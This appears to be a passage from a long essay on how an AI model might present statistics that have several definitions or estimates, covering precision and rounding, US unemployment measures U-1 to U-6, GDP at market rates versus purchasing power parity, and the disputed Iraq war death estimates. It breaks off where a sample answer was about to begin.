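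Readers may not make the same inference when the number comes from a computer. Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, asked 112 people online to estimate what a shop had paid for a DVD drive. When a retailer gave the selling price as $30, people guessed that the shop had paid $8.20 less, but when the price was $29.75, they guessed only $4.70 less. The difference between the two conditions was 0.82 standard deviations, a large effect by the usual conventions. When a computer program supplied the price, the difference was 0.1 standard deviations and not statistically significant.

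That result is weak evidence about AI assistants. The groups were small, and the program reported an average across three shops while the retailer quoted a single price, so the source was not the only difference. The program also only displayed "Fetching price data and calculating" and then a result. An assistant writes in full sentences and can discuss its answer, which may lead people to treat it more like a human speaker.

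More digits don't always make a figure more convincing. *Risk Estimates From an Online Risk Calculator Are More Believable* (Witteman, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment in which 3,422 US adults used a mock website that gave them a hypothetical lifetime risk of kidney cancer. Some saw 2%, and others saw a nearby figure with up to three decimal places, such as 2.133%. The share who found the estimate highly believable was 7 to 10 percentage points higher for the whole number. The effect was small, since the number of decimals explained only about 0.3% of the variation in ratings, but it was the opposite of the effect in the experiments with human advisers.

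Differences in subject matter may explain some of the disagreement. Nobody can know a person's lifetime cancer risk to a thousandth of a percent, while a price of $63 is easy to believe. Yet *How numeric advice precision affects advice taking* (Schultze, 2020), a preregistered study of 195 people, looked for a point at which overly precise advice would backfire and did not find one. People generally relied more on advice as it became more precise, though not at every step. An assistant therefore can't assume readers will discount digits that its method doesn't support.

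### How many digits to give

Rounding also helps readers use a number. In *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition*, Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein (2022) gave 1,047 people short news stories with either exact figures, such as 28,752 students admitted out of 41,282 applicants, or figures rounded to one digit, such as 30,000 out of 40,000. They then asked them to recall the figures and make simple estimates from them, such as the percentage admitted. An answer counted as correct if it was within 10% of the exact value, even for people who had seen only the rounded one.

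| Task | Saw exact figures | Saw rounded figures |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling a figure | 49% correct | 68% correct |
| Making an estimate | 27% correct | 60% correct |

The researchers had adjusted the figures so that rounding never changed them by more than 10%, but rounding an ordinary number to one digit can change it by more. For example, 14,900 becomes 10,000, which is a third too low. Rounding to two digits is a safer default because it never changes a figure by more than 5%, and rounding to three limits the error to 0.5%. Readers seem happy with either. When Nguyen and colleagues asked 72 people to judge possible roundings for a newspaper, about 80% accepted two or three leading digits, whether the number was in the thousands or the billions.

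An assistant should do the arithmetic before rounding. Over 10,000 miles, a 45-mpg car uses 222 gallons and a 48-mpg car uses 208, a difference of 14. Rounding the totals to 220 and 210 before subtracting would give a difference of only 10. If the data don't support even two digits, the assistant can give one digit or a range, though a range may affect how much readers trust the figure.

### Which unit to put first

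The best unit to lead with is usually the one that measures the total the user cares about. For someone trying to cut fuel use, that is gallons or dollars a year. Annual gallons are also whole numbers, so the reader compares 667 with 526 instead of 6.67 with 5.26. *The Power of Numeric Evidence in Science Communication*, a review of research on presenting numbers, similarly recommends reducing the effort readers need to make sense of them.

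If a user asks which of two cars to replace first, the assistant might reply, "Replacing the pickup first would save more fuel. If you drive each car 10,000 miles a year, going from 10 to 20 mpg saves 500 gallons, while going from 25 to 50 mpg saves 200." The reply includes miles per gallon because the user will see it on the window sticker, but it compares the options by gallons saved.

A second unit also helps when the reader has no feel for the first. Nguyen and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people made better estimates after reading that 251,827 square miles is "about the size of Texas". But they also describe a tool that added familiar comparisons to news stories. Readers found it helpful, but it didn't reliably improve their estimates. A comparison to Texas may not help a reader in Jakarta who doesn't know how big Texas is.

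One unit is often enough. Someone in Ohio who asks what mileage a particular car gets wants a number such as 32 mpg and doesn't need the British mpg figure, the liters per 100 kilometers or the annual gallons.

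## Official statistics with more than one definition

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes six unemployment rates every month. Each counts different people, so one rate cannot be converted into another the way miles per gallon can be converted into gallons per mile. In October 2026, the six rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.9%, and the headline rate was 4.1%.

### Who counts as unemployed

The rates come from a monthly survey of about 60,000 households. Under the rules in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), people are unemployed if they did no work during the survey week, were available for a job and had actively tried to find one in the past four weeks. Workers on temporary layoff count as unemployed even if they aren't looking. Claiming unemployment benefits makes no difference, and anyone who worked a single paid shift during the week counts as employed.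 The labor force is everyone who is employed or unemployed.

| Measure | Whom it counts | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| U-1 | People unemployed for at least 15 weeks | 1.9% |
| U-2 | People who lost a job or finished a temporary one | 1.9% |
| U-3 (official rate) | All unemployed people | 4.1% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus "discouraged workers", who have stopped looking for a reason to do with the job market | 4.4% |
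| U-5 | U-4 plus others who want a job, could take one and have looked in the past year but not the past four weeks | 5.1% |
| U-6 | U-5 plus part-time workers who want full-time work but can't get it | 7.9% |

The counts behind U-3 and U-6 explain the gap between them:

U-3 = 7.07 million ÷ 170.68 million = 4.1%

U-6 = (7.07 + 1.64 + 4.84) million ÷ (170.68 + 1.64) million = 7.9%

The 1.64 million people whom U-4 and U-5 add weren't in the labor force, so they are added to both the numerator and the denominator. The 4.84 million part-time workers account for about three-quarters of the gap between U-3 and U-6. More than a third of the people in U-6 have a job, so an assistant that reported 7.9% of the workforce as "out of work" would be wrong.

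One person can move in and out of these measures within a year. Suppose a cashier loses her job and applies for others. Both U-3 and U-6 count her. After two months she decides that nobody is hiring and stops applying. Four weeks later she drops out of U-3, but she still wants a job and remains in U-6. Then a shop offers her 25 hours a week when she wants 40. The official definition now counts her as employed, but U-6 still includes her. Marketplace's *The number of part-time workers who want full-time jobs fell in November* (2026) describes retail workers in this position.

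If she had instead gone more than a year without looking for work, neither measure would have included her. About 6 million people outside the labor force said in October that they wanted a job, but U-6, the broadest official measure, counts only 1.64 million of them. Adding the rest would give a rate of about 10%, which the bureau does not publish.

### Why the official rate is a good default

Most people who ask for "the unemployment rate" want the figure they have seen in the news. The bureau labels U-3 the official rate, and users will probably compare the answer with another U-3 figure. An assistant could reply, "4.0% in November 2026, by the official measure, which counts people without a job who have looked for one in the past four weeks." The one-clause definition lets the cashier see that the figure may not include her. The 4.0% is the newest official rate, reported in Scripps News'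 *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026).

Giving U-6 as well could confuse readers who don't know its usual level, because many would judge this broader rate by the standards of the narrower one. Next to an official rate of 4.1%, a U-6 of 7.9% looks alarming. According to Calculated Risk (2025), an economics blog, U-6 has ranged from a record low of 6.6% in December 2022 to a record high of 22.9% in April 2020.

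The default is less safe for questions about change. Between September and October 2026, U-3 fell from 4.2% to 4.1% while U-6 rose from 7.6% to 7.9%, so "Did unemployment fall in October?" could get opposite answers. Most of the fall in U-3 was rounding, since the unrounded rate went from about 4.18% to 4.14%. The rise in U-6 came mainly from 339,000 more people working part-time involuntarily. The total number of such workers fell by 8% the next month, Marketplace reports, which alone would have lowered U-6 by about 0.2 percentage points. A good answer for October would be that the official rate barely moved while involuntary part-time work increased.

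### The world's largest economy

The answer to "Which is the world's largest economy?" also depends on the definition. Comparing China's GDP with that of the United States requires converting yuan into dollars, and there are two standard ways to do it.

Market exchange rates are the rates at which people trade currencies. In 2025 a dollar bought about 7.2 yuan. Purchasing power parity (PPP) uses the rate at which a given set of goods and services would cost the same in two countries, so it adjusts for price differences between places much as a price index adjusts for price changes between years.

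Suppose a haircut costs 34 yuan in Chengdu and $10 in Cleveland. At the market rate, the Chinese haircut adds only $4.72 to a GDP comparison, even though the barber does the same work. At 3.4 yuan to the dollar, both haircuts add $10. Statisticians average price ratios like this one across a wide range of goods and services, and for China in 2025 the overall result was also about 3.4. China's GDP that year was roughly 140 trillion yuan:

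140 trillion yuan ÷ 7.2 ≈ $19 trillion at market exchange rates

140 trillion yuan ÷ 3.4 ≈ $41 trillion at purchasing power parity

The International Monetary Fund's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2025 gave these estimates for 2025:

| Method | United States | China | Larger economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | $30.6 trillion | $19.4 trillion | United States, by 58% |
| Purchasing power parity | $30.6 trillion | $41.0 trillion | China, by 34% |

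The American figure is the same in both rows because the dollar is the unit of comparison. The IMF updates its estimates at least twice a year, but ordinary revisions are far too small to change either ranking. The official US figure for 2025 is now $30.8 trillion, less than 1% above the IMF's estimate.

Market rates suit questions about what a country can buy from the rest of the world. A Chinese refinery that imports oil has to pay the world price, even if haircuts are cheap in China. But market rates fluctuate. If the yuan lost 10% against the dollar, China's GDP in dollars would also fall by 10%, even if the country produced as much as before.

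PPP is better for comparing how much two countries produce, but it relies on price surveys that are hard to do well. Statisticians have to find products that are comparable in both countries and decide how much weight each should get. In 2007, the World Bank published new survey results that cut the estimated size of China's economy by about 40%. An assistant that gives the PPP figure should therefore round it to the nearest trillion.

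China is poorer per person than the United States by either method. Even at PPP, its output per head is about $29,000, compared with about $90,000 for the United States. A user who asks which economy is largest because they want to know where people live best needs these figures more than a second ranking.

### When to give both figures

These examples suggest that an assistant should decide whether to give two figures by considering if there is an accepted default and if the other method would overturn the answer, rather than by the size of the gap. The two cases differ in both respects, although their gaps are about equally large. U-6 is 1.9 times U-3, and China's PPP figure is 2.1 times its market figure.

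One agency produces all six unemployment rates and designates one as official, but no agency is responsible for choosing an official method for comparing GDP. The IMF weights countries by purchasing power when it calculates world growth, while the World Bank's main forecasts use market exchange rates. If a user asks which economy is largest and an assistant answers "the United States, at market exchange rates", the assistant has named its method. But the user could easily remember only "the United States" and never learn that China ranks first by purchasing power, which is also in everyday official use.

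A reasonable rule would be to state the default when an official definition exists, and to give both figures when a different method in serious use would reverse the ranking. For the economy question, the reply could be: "The United States has the largest economy at market exchange rates, at about $31 trillion in 2025 compared with China's $19 trillion. Adjusted for what money buys in each country, China's economy is larger, at about $41 trillion." This reply is short enough that asking a clarifying question first would not save the user any time.

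The rule works less well when an official series contains a break. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the American labor force shrank by 1 million over the past year. The economist Guy Berger (2026) disputes this in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*. He explains that the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates every January but doesn't revise the earlier months to match. Comparing November 2026 with November 2025 therefore mixes a real change with a change in the population estimates. An experimental series from the bureau, which smooths out the break, shows the labor force growing by 337,000.

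The assistant should lead with the labor force growth of 337,000, because the published series, which shows a fall, contains a known distortion. It should call the growth series experimental and mention the published fall, since the user may have seen it elsewhere. This would be better than reporting only the fall, as a simple preference for official figures would require, or giving both numbers without favoring one, as the rule about reversals would. Berger adds that population estimates due within weeks could change the result again. The unemployment rate is much less affected, because the adjustment changes both its numerator and its denominator.

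### Whether a shared default fixes a term's meaning

Even a clearly labelled default could have an undesirable effect if hundreds of millions of people get the same one. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for cases where a language model applies just one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people normally argue about what it should mean. Its examples include "hate speech" and a "qualified" job candidate. In 2023 an Iowa school district used ChatGPT to identify library books containing "sex acts", which a new law prohibited, and so left the model to interpret the law's wording.

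People and institutions also often settle on a single meaning, so the argument depends on models being different. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give three reasons why they are. Models are cheap and always available, so one habit of interpretation can affect a huge number of conversations. Users often treat a polished reply as the final answer, when they might have taken a person's reply as one opinion. And institutions usually have procedures, named authors and a way to appeal, all of which a model's choice typically lacks.

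The researchers think the consequences could build up. In "interpretive lock-in", people reuse a model's output until its first interpretation becomes the default and displaces the others. In "monoculture", different models all converge on the same interpretation. The researchers also warn of "deliberative closure", in which people stop weighing the possible meanings for themselves. Their example, from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, is American law school rankings. Before one ranking became dominant, applicants typically read about schools, visited them and worked out what they wanted from a legal education. Afterwards, they could adopt the ranking's definition of "best" instead.

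As with a default measure of diversity, if every popular assistant answered "the United States" when asked for the largest economy, people might not learn that the answer depends on the measure. They also might not learn that "unemployed" has more than one definition if students, journalists and AI agents that choose their own outcome measures all took U-3 from the same few models. But this argument rests on analogy and examples. Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not measure whether people who use assistants come to hold narrower ideas of unemployment or anything else.

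Statisticians reasonably reply that figures are comparable only if people agree on a definition. An unemployment rate of 4.1% means little until it is compared with last year's rate or another country's, and both rates must follow the same rules. If one assistant favored U-3 and another U-6, two users could argue about whether unemployment was 4% or 8% even if they agreed about every worker's situation. A definition also needs a cutoff. Whether someone is still "looking for work" is a matter of degree, and a four-week limit is somewhat arbitrary, but changing it every month would make the monthly figures impossible to compare.

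The official US unemployment rate, U-3, has most of the safeguards that Gur-Arieh and colleagues find missing from models. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes its rules and five alternative measures, so critics can see whom each measure leaves out. A model that reports U-3 by name is passing on a public institution's definition rather than inventing its own, as it might for "hate speech". The researchers also accept that models must often choose one meaning to be useful.

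This reply supports using the same definition within each comparison, but not using one definition for everything, since U-6 can be compared with earlier values of U-6. It also doesn't support leaving the definition out, because readers can't check that two rates are comparable without knowing what each one counts. Stating the default definition therefore addresses most of both concerns. It may still entrench U-3 a little, since few people will ask about the alternatives, but the benefit of comparable figures seems to outweigh that.

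### When the wording or a dispute points to a definition

Users often signal which definition they want. "Headline" or "official" unemployment means U-3, while "underemployment" usually means U-6. "Nominal GDP" usually means GDP converted at market exchange rates. A question about how many Americans have a job calls for the household survey, which counted 163.6 million employed people in October 2026. A question about the number of jobs better fits the employer survey, which counted 159.3 million. The employer survey counts a person with two payroll jobs twice and leaves out farm workers and many of the self-employed.

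Some of the wording people use is misleading. People who ask about workers who have "given up looking" may expect U-6, but most of the people U-6 adds to the official count have jobs. The count of discouraged workers, 448,000 in October, is a much closer match. The phrase "real unemployment rate" generally means U-6 too, but it suggests that the official rate is fake. An assistant can give the U-6 rate, 7.9%, and add that the same agency publishes both rates from the same survey.

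In political disputes, people on each side may choose the measure that helps their case. The Center for American Progress (2026), a left-leaning think tank, responded to an official unemployment rate (U-3) of 4.3% in May 2026 by citing the broader measures as signs of underlying weakness. That is a fair use, because U-3 doesn't capture the real problem of someone who can't get enough hours.

Switching measures halfway through a comparison is unfair. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, U-3 went from 4.2% in May 2025 to 4.1% in October 2026, and U-6 went from 7.8% to 7.9%. Someone who compared U-3 in May 2025 with U-6 in October 2026 could claim that unemployment had nearly doubled. An assistant that sees a mixed comparison should correct it, whichever party it favors.

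Even a correctly labelled statistic can support the wrong conclusion. For example, the long-term share of unemployment can rise without the job market getting worse. In November 2026, 28% of unemployed Americans had been looking for work for at least 27 weeks, the highest share since December 2021. Berger points out that the number of people unemployed for 15 weeks or more had hardly changed over the year, while short-term unemployment had fallen. The long-term share rose because other people were finding work faster or not losing their jobs. An assistant asked about long-term unemployment should give the number of people along with the share.

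When a user questions the official figure, the assistant should give both measures, even though one is the official default. Someone who asks "Is unemployment really as low as the government claims?" has already heard the official rate and doubts it, so repeating it alone won't help. A better reply would be: "The official rate was 4.1% in October 2026. A broader government measure, which adds people who want work but haven't looked recently and part-timers who want full-time hours, was 7.9%. Both were within 0.1 points of their May 2025 levels."

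That reply should be the same for a supporter of the government and for an opponent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues warn that models tuned to different political groups could give each group its own meaning for the same word. The assistant also doesn't have to decide whether the job market is good. Analysts disagreed about that in November, though they all had the same 4.0% figure. Rainey wrote that the rate had fallen for "the wrong reason", because people had left the workforce, and quoted the economist Carl Weinberg, who called the report "awesomely strong". The workforce shrank by about 178,000 that month, and the bureau's threshold for a statistically significant change in employment in the same survey is about 650,000, so an assistant should be wary of using the drop to support either view.

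## Estimates of deaths in the Iraq war

The six American unemployment rates are all correct, because each counts a different group. Estimates of deaths in the Iraq war also count different things, but that explains only part of the gap between them. Two of the best-known estimates cover the same kind of death over the same period and still differ by a factor of four, so at least one must be badly wrong. An assistant that presented them as equally good would mislead the user.

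### Civilian, violent and excess deaths

Violent deaths are deaths from gunfire, bombs, air strikes and other weapons. Counts of civilian deaths leave out soldiers and insurgents. Excess deaths are deaths from any cause beyond those that would have happened without the war. They include the deaths of people with treatable illnesses who died because the local hospital had stopped working. Researchers usually estimate excess deaths by assuming that the pre-war death rate would have continued.

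Suppose a town had 50 deaths in the year before a war and 80 in the first year of fighting. If 20 of the 80 people died violently, and five of those 20 were combatants, it would be correct to report 30 excess deaths, 20 violent deaths or 15 violent deaths of civilians.

Iraq Body Count tallies civilians who died violently after the US-led invasion of March 2003, mainly using media reports. The other main estimates come from household surveys, in which interviewers asked families about deaths in their households. The most famous of these is *Mortality after the 2003 invasion of Iraq* (Burnham, Lafta and colleagues, 2006), published in *The Lancet*. *Violence-Related Mortality in Iraq from 2002 to 2006* (Alkhuzai, Ahmad and colleagues, 2008) reports the results of the Iraq Family Health Survey, which Iraqi ministries ran with the World Health Organization. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with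 the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, 2013) covers a longer period.

| Source | Deaths counted | Period | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | Documented violent deaths of civilians | March 2003 to February 2025 | 187,499 to 211,046 | None |
| Burnham and colleagues | Excess deaths | March 2003 to June 2006 | 654,965 | 392,979 to 942,636 |
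| Burnham and colleagues | Violent deaths, including combatants | March 2003 to June 2006 | 601,027 | 426,369 to 793,663 |
| Alkhuzai and colleagues | Violent deaths, including combatants | March 2003 to June 2006 | 151,000 | 104,000 to 223,000 |
| Hagopian and colleagues | Excess deaths | March 2003 to June 2011 | 405,000 | 48,000 to 751,000 |
| Hagopian and colleagues | Violent deaths at ages 15 to 60 | March 2003 to June 2011 | 132,000 | 89,000 to 174,000 |

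The demographer Beth Osborne Daponte explains in *Wartime estimates of Iraqi civilian casualties* (2007) that Iraq Body Count's range reflects uncertainty about how many people died in each incident. It is not a confidence interval. An earlier version of the project's website, *The public record of violent deaths following the 2003 invasion of Iraq*, listed at most 208,877 civilian deaths, but 288,000 violent deaths including combatants.

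The last two rows of the table come from the same survey and do not conflict. The 405,000 includes deaths from illness and deaths of children, while the 132,000 covers only adults who died violently. Hagopian and colleagues also raised the 405,000 to 461,000 to allow for families who had left the country and so could not answer. They assumed 2 million emigrants in households of 5.34 people, 14.9% of which had lost someone:

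2,000,000 ÷ 5.34 × 0.149 ≈ 55,800 deaths

This adjustment is rough because it counts every death in those households as a result of the war, though some would have happened anyway. The researchers also gave no interval for the new total, so an assistant that quotes "nearly half a million" should mention how uncertain the original 405,000 was.

### From interviews to a national total

In a cluster survey, researchers choose a limited number of places at random and interview a group of neighbors in each, which is faster and safer than interviewing households scattered across a country at war. Burnham and colleagues divided 50 clusters among Iraq's governorates, or provinces, roughly in proportion to population, then chose areas within each governorate in a similar way. In each area, the team picked a main street at random, then a residential street that crossed it, then a house on that street.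 They went door to door from there until they had interviewed 40 households. The researchers dropped three clusters because of mix-ups over locations, which left 47 clusters and 1,849 households.

The interviewers, all doctors, asked each family to list who had lived in the household at the start of 2002 and who had since been born, died or moved. They asked to see a death certificate for 545 of the 629 reported deaths, and saw one for 501. They didn't ask whether the dead had been combatants, because families would probably have concealed it and the question could have put the interviewers at risk.

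The answers gave a death rate of 5.5 per 1,000 people a year before the invasion and 13.3 afterwards. The difference of 7.8 is the excess death rate. Multiplying it by the population of the surveyed governorates and the length of the period gives a national total:

7.8 ÷ 1,000 × 26.1 million people × 3.3 years ≈ 670,000 excess deaths

The researchers worked through three shorter periods separately and got 654,965.

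The estimate of 601,027 violent deaths is based on 300 that families reported, so each reported death represents about 2,000 nationally. A single cluster can therefore change the total substantially. The economist Michael Spagat points out in *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* (2024) that one cluster listed 24 violent deaths in July 2006, after the period the estimate was meant to cover. For this reason, he suggests that readers may want to subtract about 50,000 deaths from his own recalculation of the survey's total.

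Neighbors tend to experience the same violence, so 40 households on one street provide less information than 40 in different towns. Researchers can allow for this with a method called bootstrapping. Hagopian and colleagues had a computer redraw their clusters at random 1,000 times, with some clusters appearing more than once and others not at all, and recalculated the death rates each time. They used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

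The interval for the estimate of 405,000 excess deaths is so wide partly because the researchers had to subtract one uncertain rate from another. They estimated a wartime rate of 4.55 deaths per 1,000 people a year, with an interval of 3.74 to 5.27, and a pre-war rate of 2.89, with an interval of 1.56 to 4.04. If the pre-war rate was near 4, the war caused far fewer than 405,000 excess deaths.

### How much disagreement remains after matching

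Iraq Body Count's monthly table lists 52,228 civilian deaths from March 2003 to June 2006, using the higher count for each month. From a survey, Burnham and colleagues estimated 654,965 excess deaths for the same period, about 12.5 times as many. Excluding non-violent deaths lowers the survey estimate to 601,027. Spagat adds combatants to Iraq Body Count's tally, raising it to about 77,000. The survey estimate is still nearly eight times the tally. Matching the definitions removes about 79,000 of the original difference of roughly 603,000.

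The Family Health Survey and Burnham and colleagues' survey can be compared directly, because both estimated violent deaths of civilians and combatants up to June 2006. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the fourfold gap between their estimates, because the bottom of Burnham and colleagues' interval, 426,369, is nearly twice the top of the Family Health Survey's, 223,000.

The surveys also differ on whether violent deaths increased during the war. Alkhuzai and colleagues estimate 128 violent deaths a day in the first 14 months and 126 a day between June 2005 and June 2006. They calculate a rise from 231 a day to 925 using Burnham and colleagues' data. The two surveys give similar numbers of non-violent deaths, 372 and 416 a day, so they differ almost entirely on violent deaths. If 925 a day were right, the Family Health Survey would have missed as many as 87% of violent deaths in the later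 period, which Alkhuzai and colleagues consider highly improbable.

Spagat recalculated the estimates for the same period, where possible with a single set of population figures. All of them include combatants.

| Data on violent deaths, March 2003 to mid-2006 | Central figure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 survey, household deaths with a certificate | 62,000 | 35,000 to 94,000 |
| 2013 survey, deaths reported by siblings | 71,000 | 50,000 to 95,000 |
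| Family Health Survey, without adjustments | 73,000 | Not available |
| Documented deaths, with combatants added | 77,000 | None |
| 2013 survey, all household deaths | 110,000 | 67,000 to 160,000 |
| Family Health Survey, with adjustments | 150,000 | 110,000 to 230,000 |
| 2006 *Lancet* survey | 670,000 | 440,000 to 930,000 |

Spagat is not neutral, because he has written papers with members of Iraq Body Count and helped start one of the main criticisms of the 2006 survey. But he published his code, and three of the rows come from the 2013 survey, which Burnham co-authored.

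The six lower figures still differ by more than a factor of two, mainly because researchers have to decide how many deaths a survey missed. In the Family Health Survey, interviewers couldn't safely visit 115 of the 1,086 clusters they had planned. Alkhuzai and colleagues estimated the deaths in most of those clusters with the help of Iraq Body Count's geographical data, which raised the violent death rate from 0.80 to 1.09 per 1,000 people a year. They then assumed that families had failed to report 35% of deaths:

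1.09 ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 1.7 per 1,000 people a year

Together the two steps roughly double the total. Spagat finds the second step poorly supported, and Alkhuzai and colleagues concede that one of the methods behind it assumes a stable population, which Iraq did not have. The researchers still had good reason to adjust for unreported deaths, because households often break up after a death, leaving nobody to report it.

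The estimate of 151,000 also leaves out any increase in deaths from illness. After the invasion, the rate of non-violent deaths in the Family Health Survey rose from 3.07 to 4.92 per 1,000 people per year. In a population of about 27 million, that would mean very roughly 170,000 more deaths by June 2006. Alkhuzai and colleagues published no such total, and they warn that families may have been less likely to report deaths from before the war. But someone who took 151,000 as the war's whole death toll could be underestimating it by half.

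### Criticisms of the 2006 survey

The most discussed criticism concerns how the interviewers chose streets. Johnson, Spagat and colleagues (2008) examined the published procedure, which starts from main streets and moves to streets that cross them. Critics argue that people on these streets were more exposed to car bombs and attacks on military vehicles, so the survey would have overestimated deaths. They call this "main street bias".

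Burnham and his co-author Les Roberts replied in Slate that every block in a chosen area had an equal chance of selection and that most violent deaths probably happened away from home. In Media Lens' *Lancet Report Co-Author Responds to Questions*, Roberts added that about a quarter of the clusters were rural and that most urban clusters covered two or three blocks. He argued that the bias would matter only if the team had favored one kind of street and the death rate there was radically different. Slate columnist Fred Kaplan answered that unemployment, fuel shortages and sectarian divisions kept many Iraqis close to home.

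Roberts is probably right that main street bias alone couldn't explain a fourfold gap. But if the team began with a list of main streets, it is hard to see how every block could have had an equal chance of being selected. The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR 2009) asked Burnham for eight items, including the questionnaire, a full account of how the team selected streets and houses, and the number of clusters that interviewers had moved for safety. Burnham replied that the survey had used standard methods, which the paper described, and that he and his colleagues had already released the data. He refused to provide anything more, and AAPOR found that he had violated its disclosure standards. Burnham was not a member, according to History News Network's *Public-Opinion Researchers Censure Hopkins Scholar Over Findings on Iraqi Deaths*.

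AAPOR's finding means that outsiders cannot check the step that critics doubt most, though it doesn't show that the estimate is wrong. A separate ruling by Burnham's university, Johns Hopkins, has less bearing on the number. The university barred him from leading research on human subjects for five years but stood by the results, according to Daily Research News Online's *Iraqi Death Toll Researcher Barred* (2009). ZNetwork quotes a correction in *The Lancet* acknowledging that many survey forms contained names, although the paper had said that interviewers would not collect identifying details. Recording names could have endangered the families, but it does not change how many deaths they reported.

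Some critics also allege that interviewers made up data. PR Watch's *Jousting with the Lancet* describes a *National Journal* article that found one group of 24 violent deaths suspiciously tidy, with 12 houses reporting one death each and six reporting two. Roberts replied that a bomb in a line of waiting men could produce such a pattern. Spagat cites further evidence of fabrication and notes that Johns Hopkins did not investigate it. An assistant can mention the allegation if a user asks about it, but shouldn't present it as established.

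Kaplan's other objection, that the pre-war death rate was too low, is weaker. He cited a United Nations figure of 10 per 1,000, which would reduce the excess rate from 7.8 to 3.3. Burnham and Roberts pointed out that Iraq's neighbors Jordan and Syria had rates below the survey's 5.5 because their populations were young. Later surveys of Iraq found even lower pre-war rates. A higher pre-war rate would also reduce only the estimate of 654,965 excess deaths. The estimate of 601,027 violent deaths would barely change, because families reported only two violent deaths from before the invasion.

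Burnham and colleagues defended their survey by noting that its results matched those of a 2004 survey by some of the same researchers. The earlier survey estimated at least 98,000 excess deaths up to September 2004, and the new data gave 112,000 for the same period. This match is weak support because the earlier estimate had an interval from 8,000 to 194,000, so many different results would have been consistent with it.

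A 2004 United Nations survey of 21,668 households estimated 24,000 war-related deaths up to May 2004. According to Spagat, the 2006 survey's data give about 100,000 violent deaths by April 2004. Roberts told Media Lens that the UN interviews dealt mainly with other topics and that a second visit to the same homes found about 50% more deaths of young children. Even if the UN survey had missed the same share of war deaths, its estimate would rise only to 36,000.

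The 2013 survey is harder for Burnham to dismiss because he helped run it. The team used twice as many clusters as the 2006 survey and chose starting points from satellite images instead of lists of streets. Hagopian and colleagues suggested that their death rates were so much lower because the new survey may have avoided biases that had inflated the earlier results, but also because people had forgotten deaths or left the country. The comparison therefore doesn't prove that the 2006 figure was too high, but together with the Family Health Survey, it makes the figure hard to defend.

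### Criticisms of counts based on reports

Defenders of the 2006 survey have a good argument that Iraq Body Count's tally is not the full toll. Journalists cannot cover every killing, and a tally can miss wounded people who die weeks later. Burnham and colleagues wrote that, apart from Bosnia, they knew of no conflict in which such counts had recorded more than 20% of the deaths that surveys found. In Guatemala, newspapers reported over half of political killings in years of low violence but under 5% in the worst years. Iraqi officials could miss deaths too. Burnham and Roberts noted that the health ministry had reported no violent deaths for July 2006 in Anbar, one of the most violent provinces.

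According to a comparison that Hagopian and colleagues cite, Iraq Body Count had captured fewer than one in four of the deaths in the Iraq War Logs, US military records that WikiLeaks published in 2010. Iraq Body Count says that further analysis of the logs may add 10,000 civilian deaths to its count, a much smaller correction than the comparison suggests. It also acknowledges that even its highest total may be missing many deaths.

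Spagat replies that the tally, with combatants added, falls in the middle of the better surveys for every period he could check. He concludes that the true number could be about 20% lower than the tally or, "at a stretch", twice as high. This supports the tally, but surveys miss deaths too, since a family that has died or fled cannot answer questions. Alkhuzai and colleagues think up to half of violent deaths may have gone unreported in their survey. The tally and the unadjusted surveys could therefore agree partly because both are too low.

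The size of the undercount is uncertain for other wars too. *The Underreported Death Toll of Wars* (2026) describes the bias in counts based on reports as unknown in extent. King and Mukaigawara (2025), in *Survey Estimates of Wartime Mortality*, point out that nobody had established the formal statistical properties of surveys that ask people about their siblings. An assistant should call Iraq Body Count's figure "documented deaths" and say that the true number is probably higher. But the undercount isn't evidence for any particular higher number, including 601,027.

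### Why one wide range misleads

In March 2007, the CBS presenter Katie Couric told viewers that estimates of the Iraqi dead ranged from 30,000 to 600,000, PR Watch reports. This range was not a good summary of the evidence. The low end matched a figure President Bush had given 15 months earlier, and Iraq Body Count had since documented about 60,000 civilian deaths. The high end was one survey's estimate of violent deaths, including combatants. A viewer could easily have mistaken the range for a margin of error and assumed that any number within it was about as likely as any other.

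The midpoint between the 52,228 documented civilian deaths and the 654,965 excess deaths, about 354,000, is meaningless because the two figures count different things. Averaging also helps little here when the estimates are of the same quantity. The midpoint between the two surveys' totals for violent deaths is 376,000, which is above the Family Health Survey's entire interval and below the 2006 survey's, so anyone who trusts either survey should think it wrong.

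A range that covers every published figure also gives the weakest study the most influence, because the most extreme estimate sets the limit. Opinion Research Business, a polling company, estimated 1,033,000 violent deaths up to August 2007. Spagat compared this poll with an earlier one by the same company. The earlier poll had asked about deaths in the family and the later one about deaths in the household, a smaller group, so the share of people reporting a death should have fallen. He found that it rose in the four central provinces that accounted for about 80% of the estimated deaths. Including this poll would extend the range to over a million without adding reliable information.

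Listing the estimates with equal space for each has a similar problem, because a reader would not learn that the Family Health Survey covered 971 clusters and the 2006 survey covered 47, or that several independent sets of data support a much lower total than the 2006 survey's. Giving several labelled figures works well for civilian, violent and excess deaths, which are different quantities. But 151,000 and 601,027 are estimates of the same quantity, so an assistant that gives both should say which has better support.

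Vague references to method can mislead in the opposite direction. Lord Triesman, a British foreign office minister, responded to the 2006 survey in Parliament by saying, "Estimates vary according to the method of collection." *Counting the dead and making the dead count* describes how he then avoided discussing the survey's quality and said that the Iraqi government was best placed to monitor the deaths. His statement was true, but because it didn't explain how the methods differed, it could be used to dismiss a good estimate as easily as a bad one. It may also leave people thinking that nobody knows anything about the death toll.

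### What an assistant could say

If a user asks how many people died in the Iraq war, an assistant could reply:

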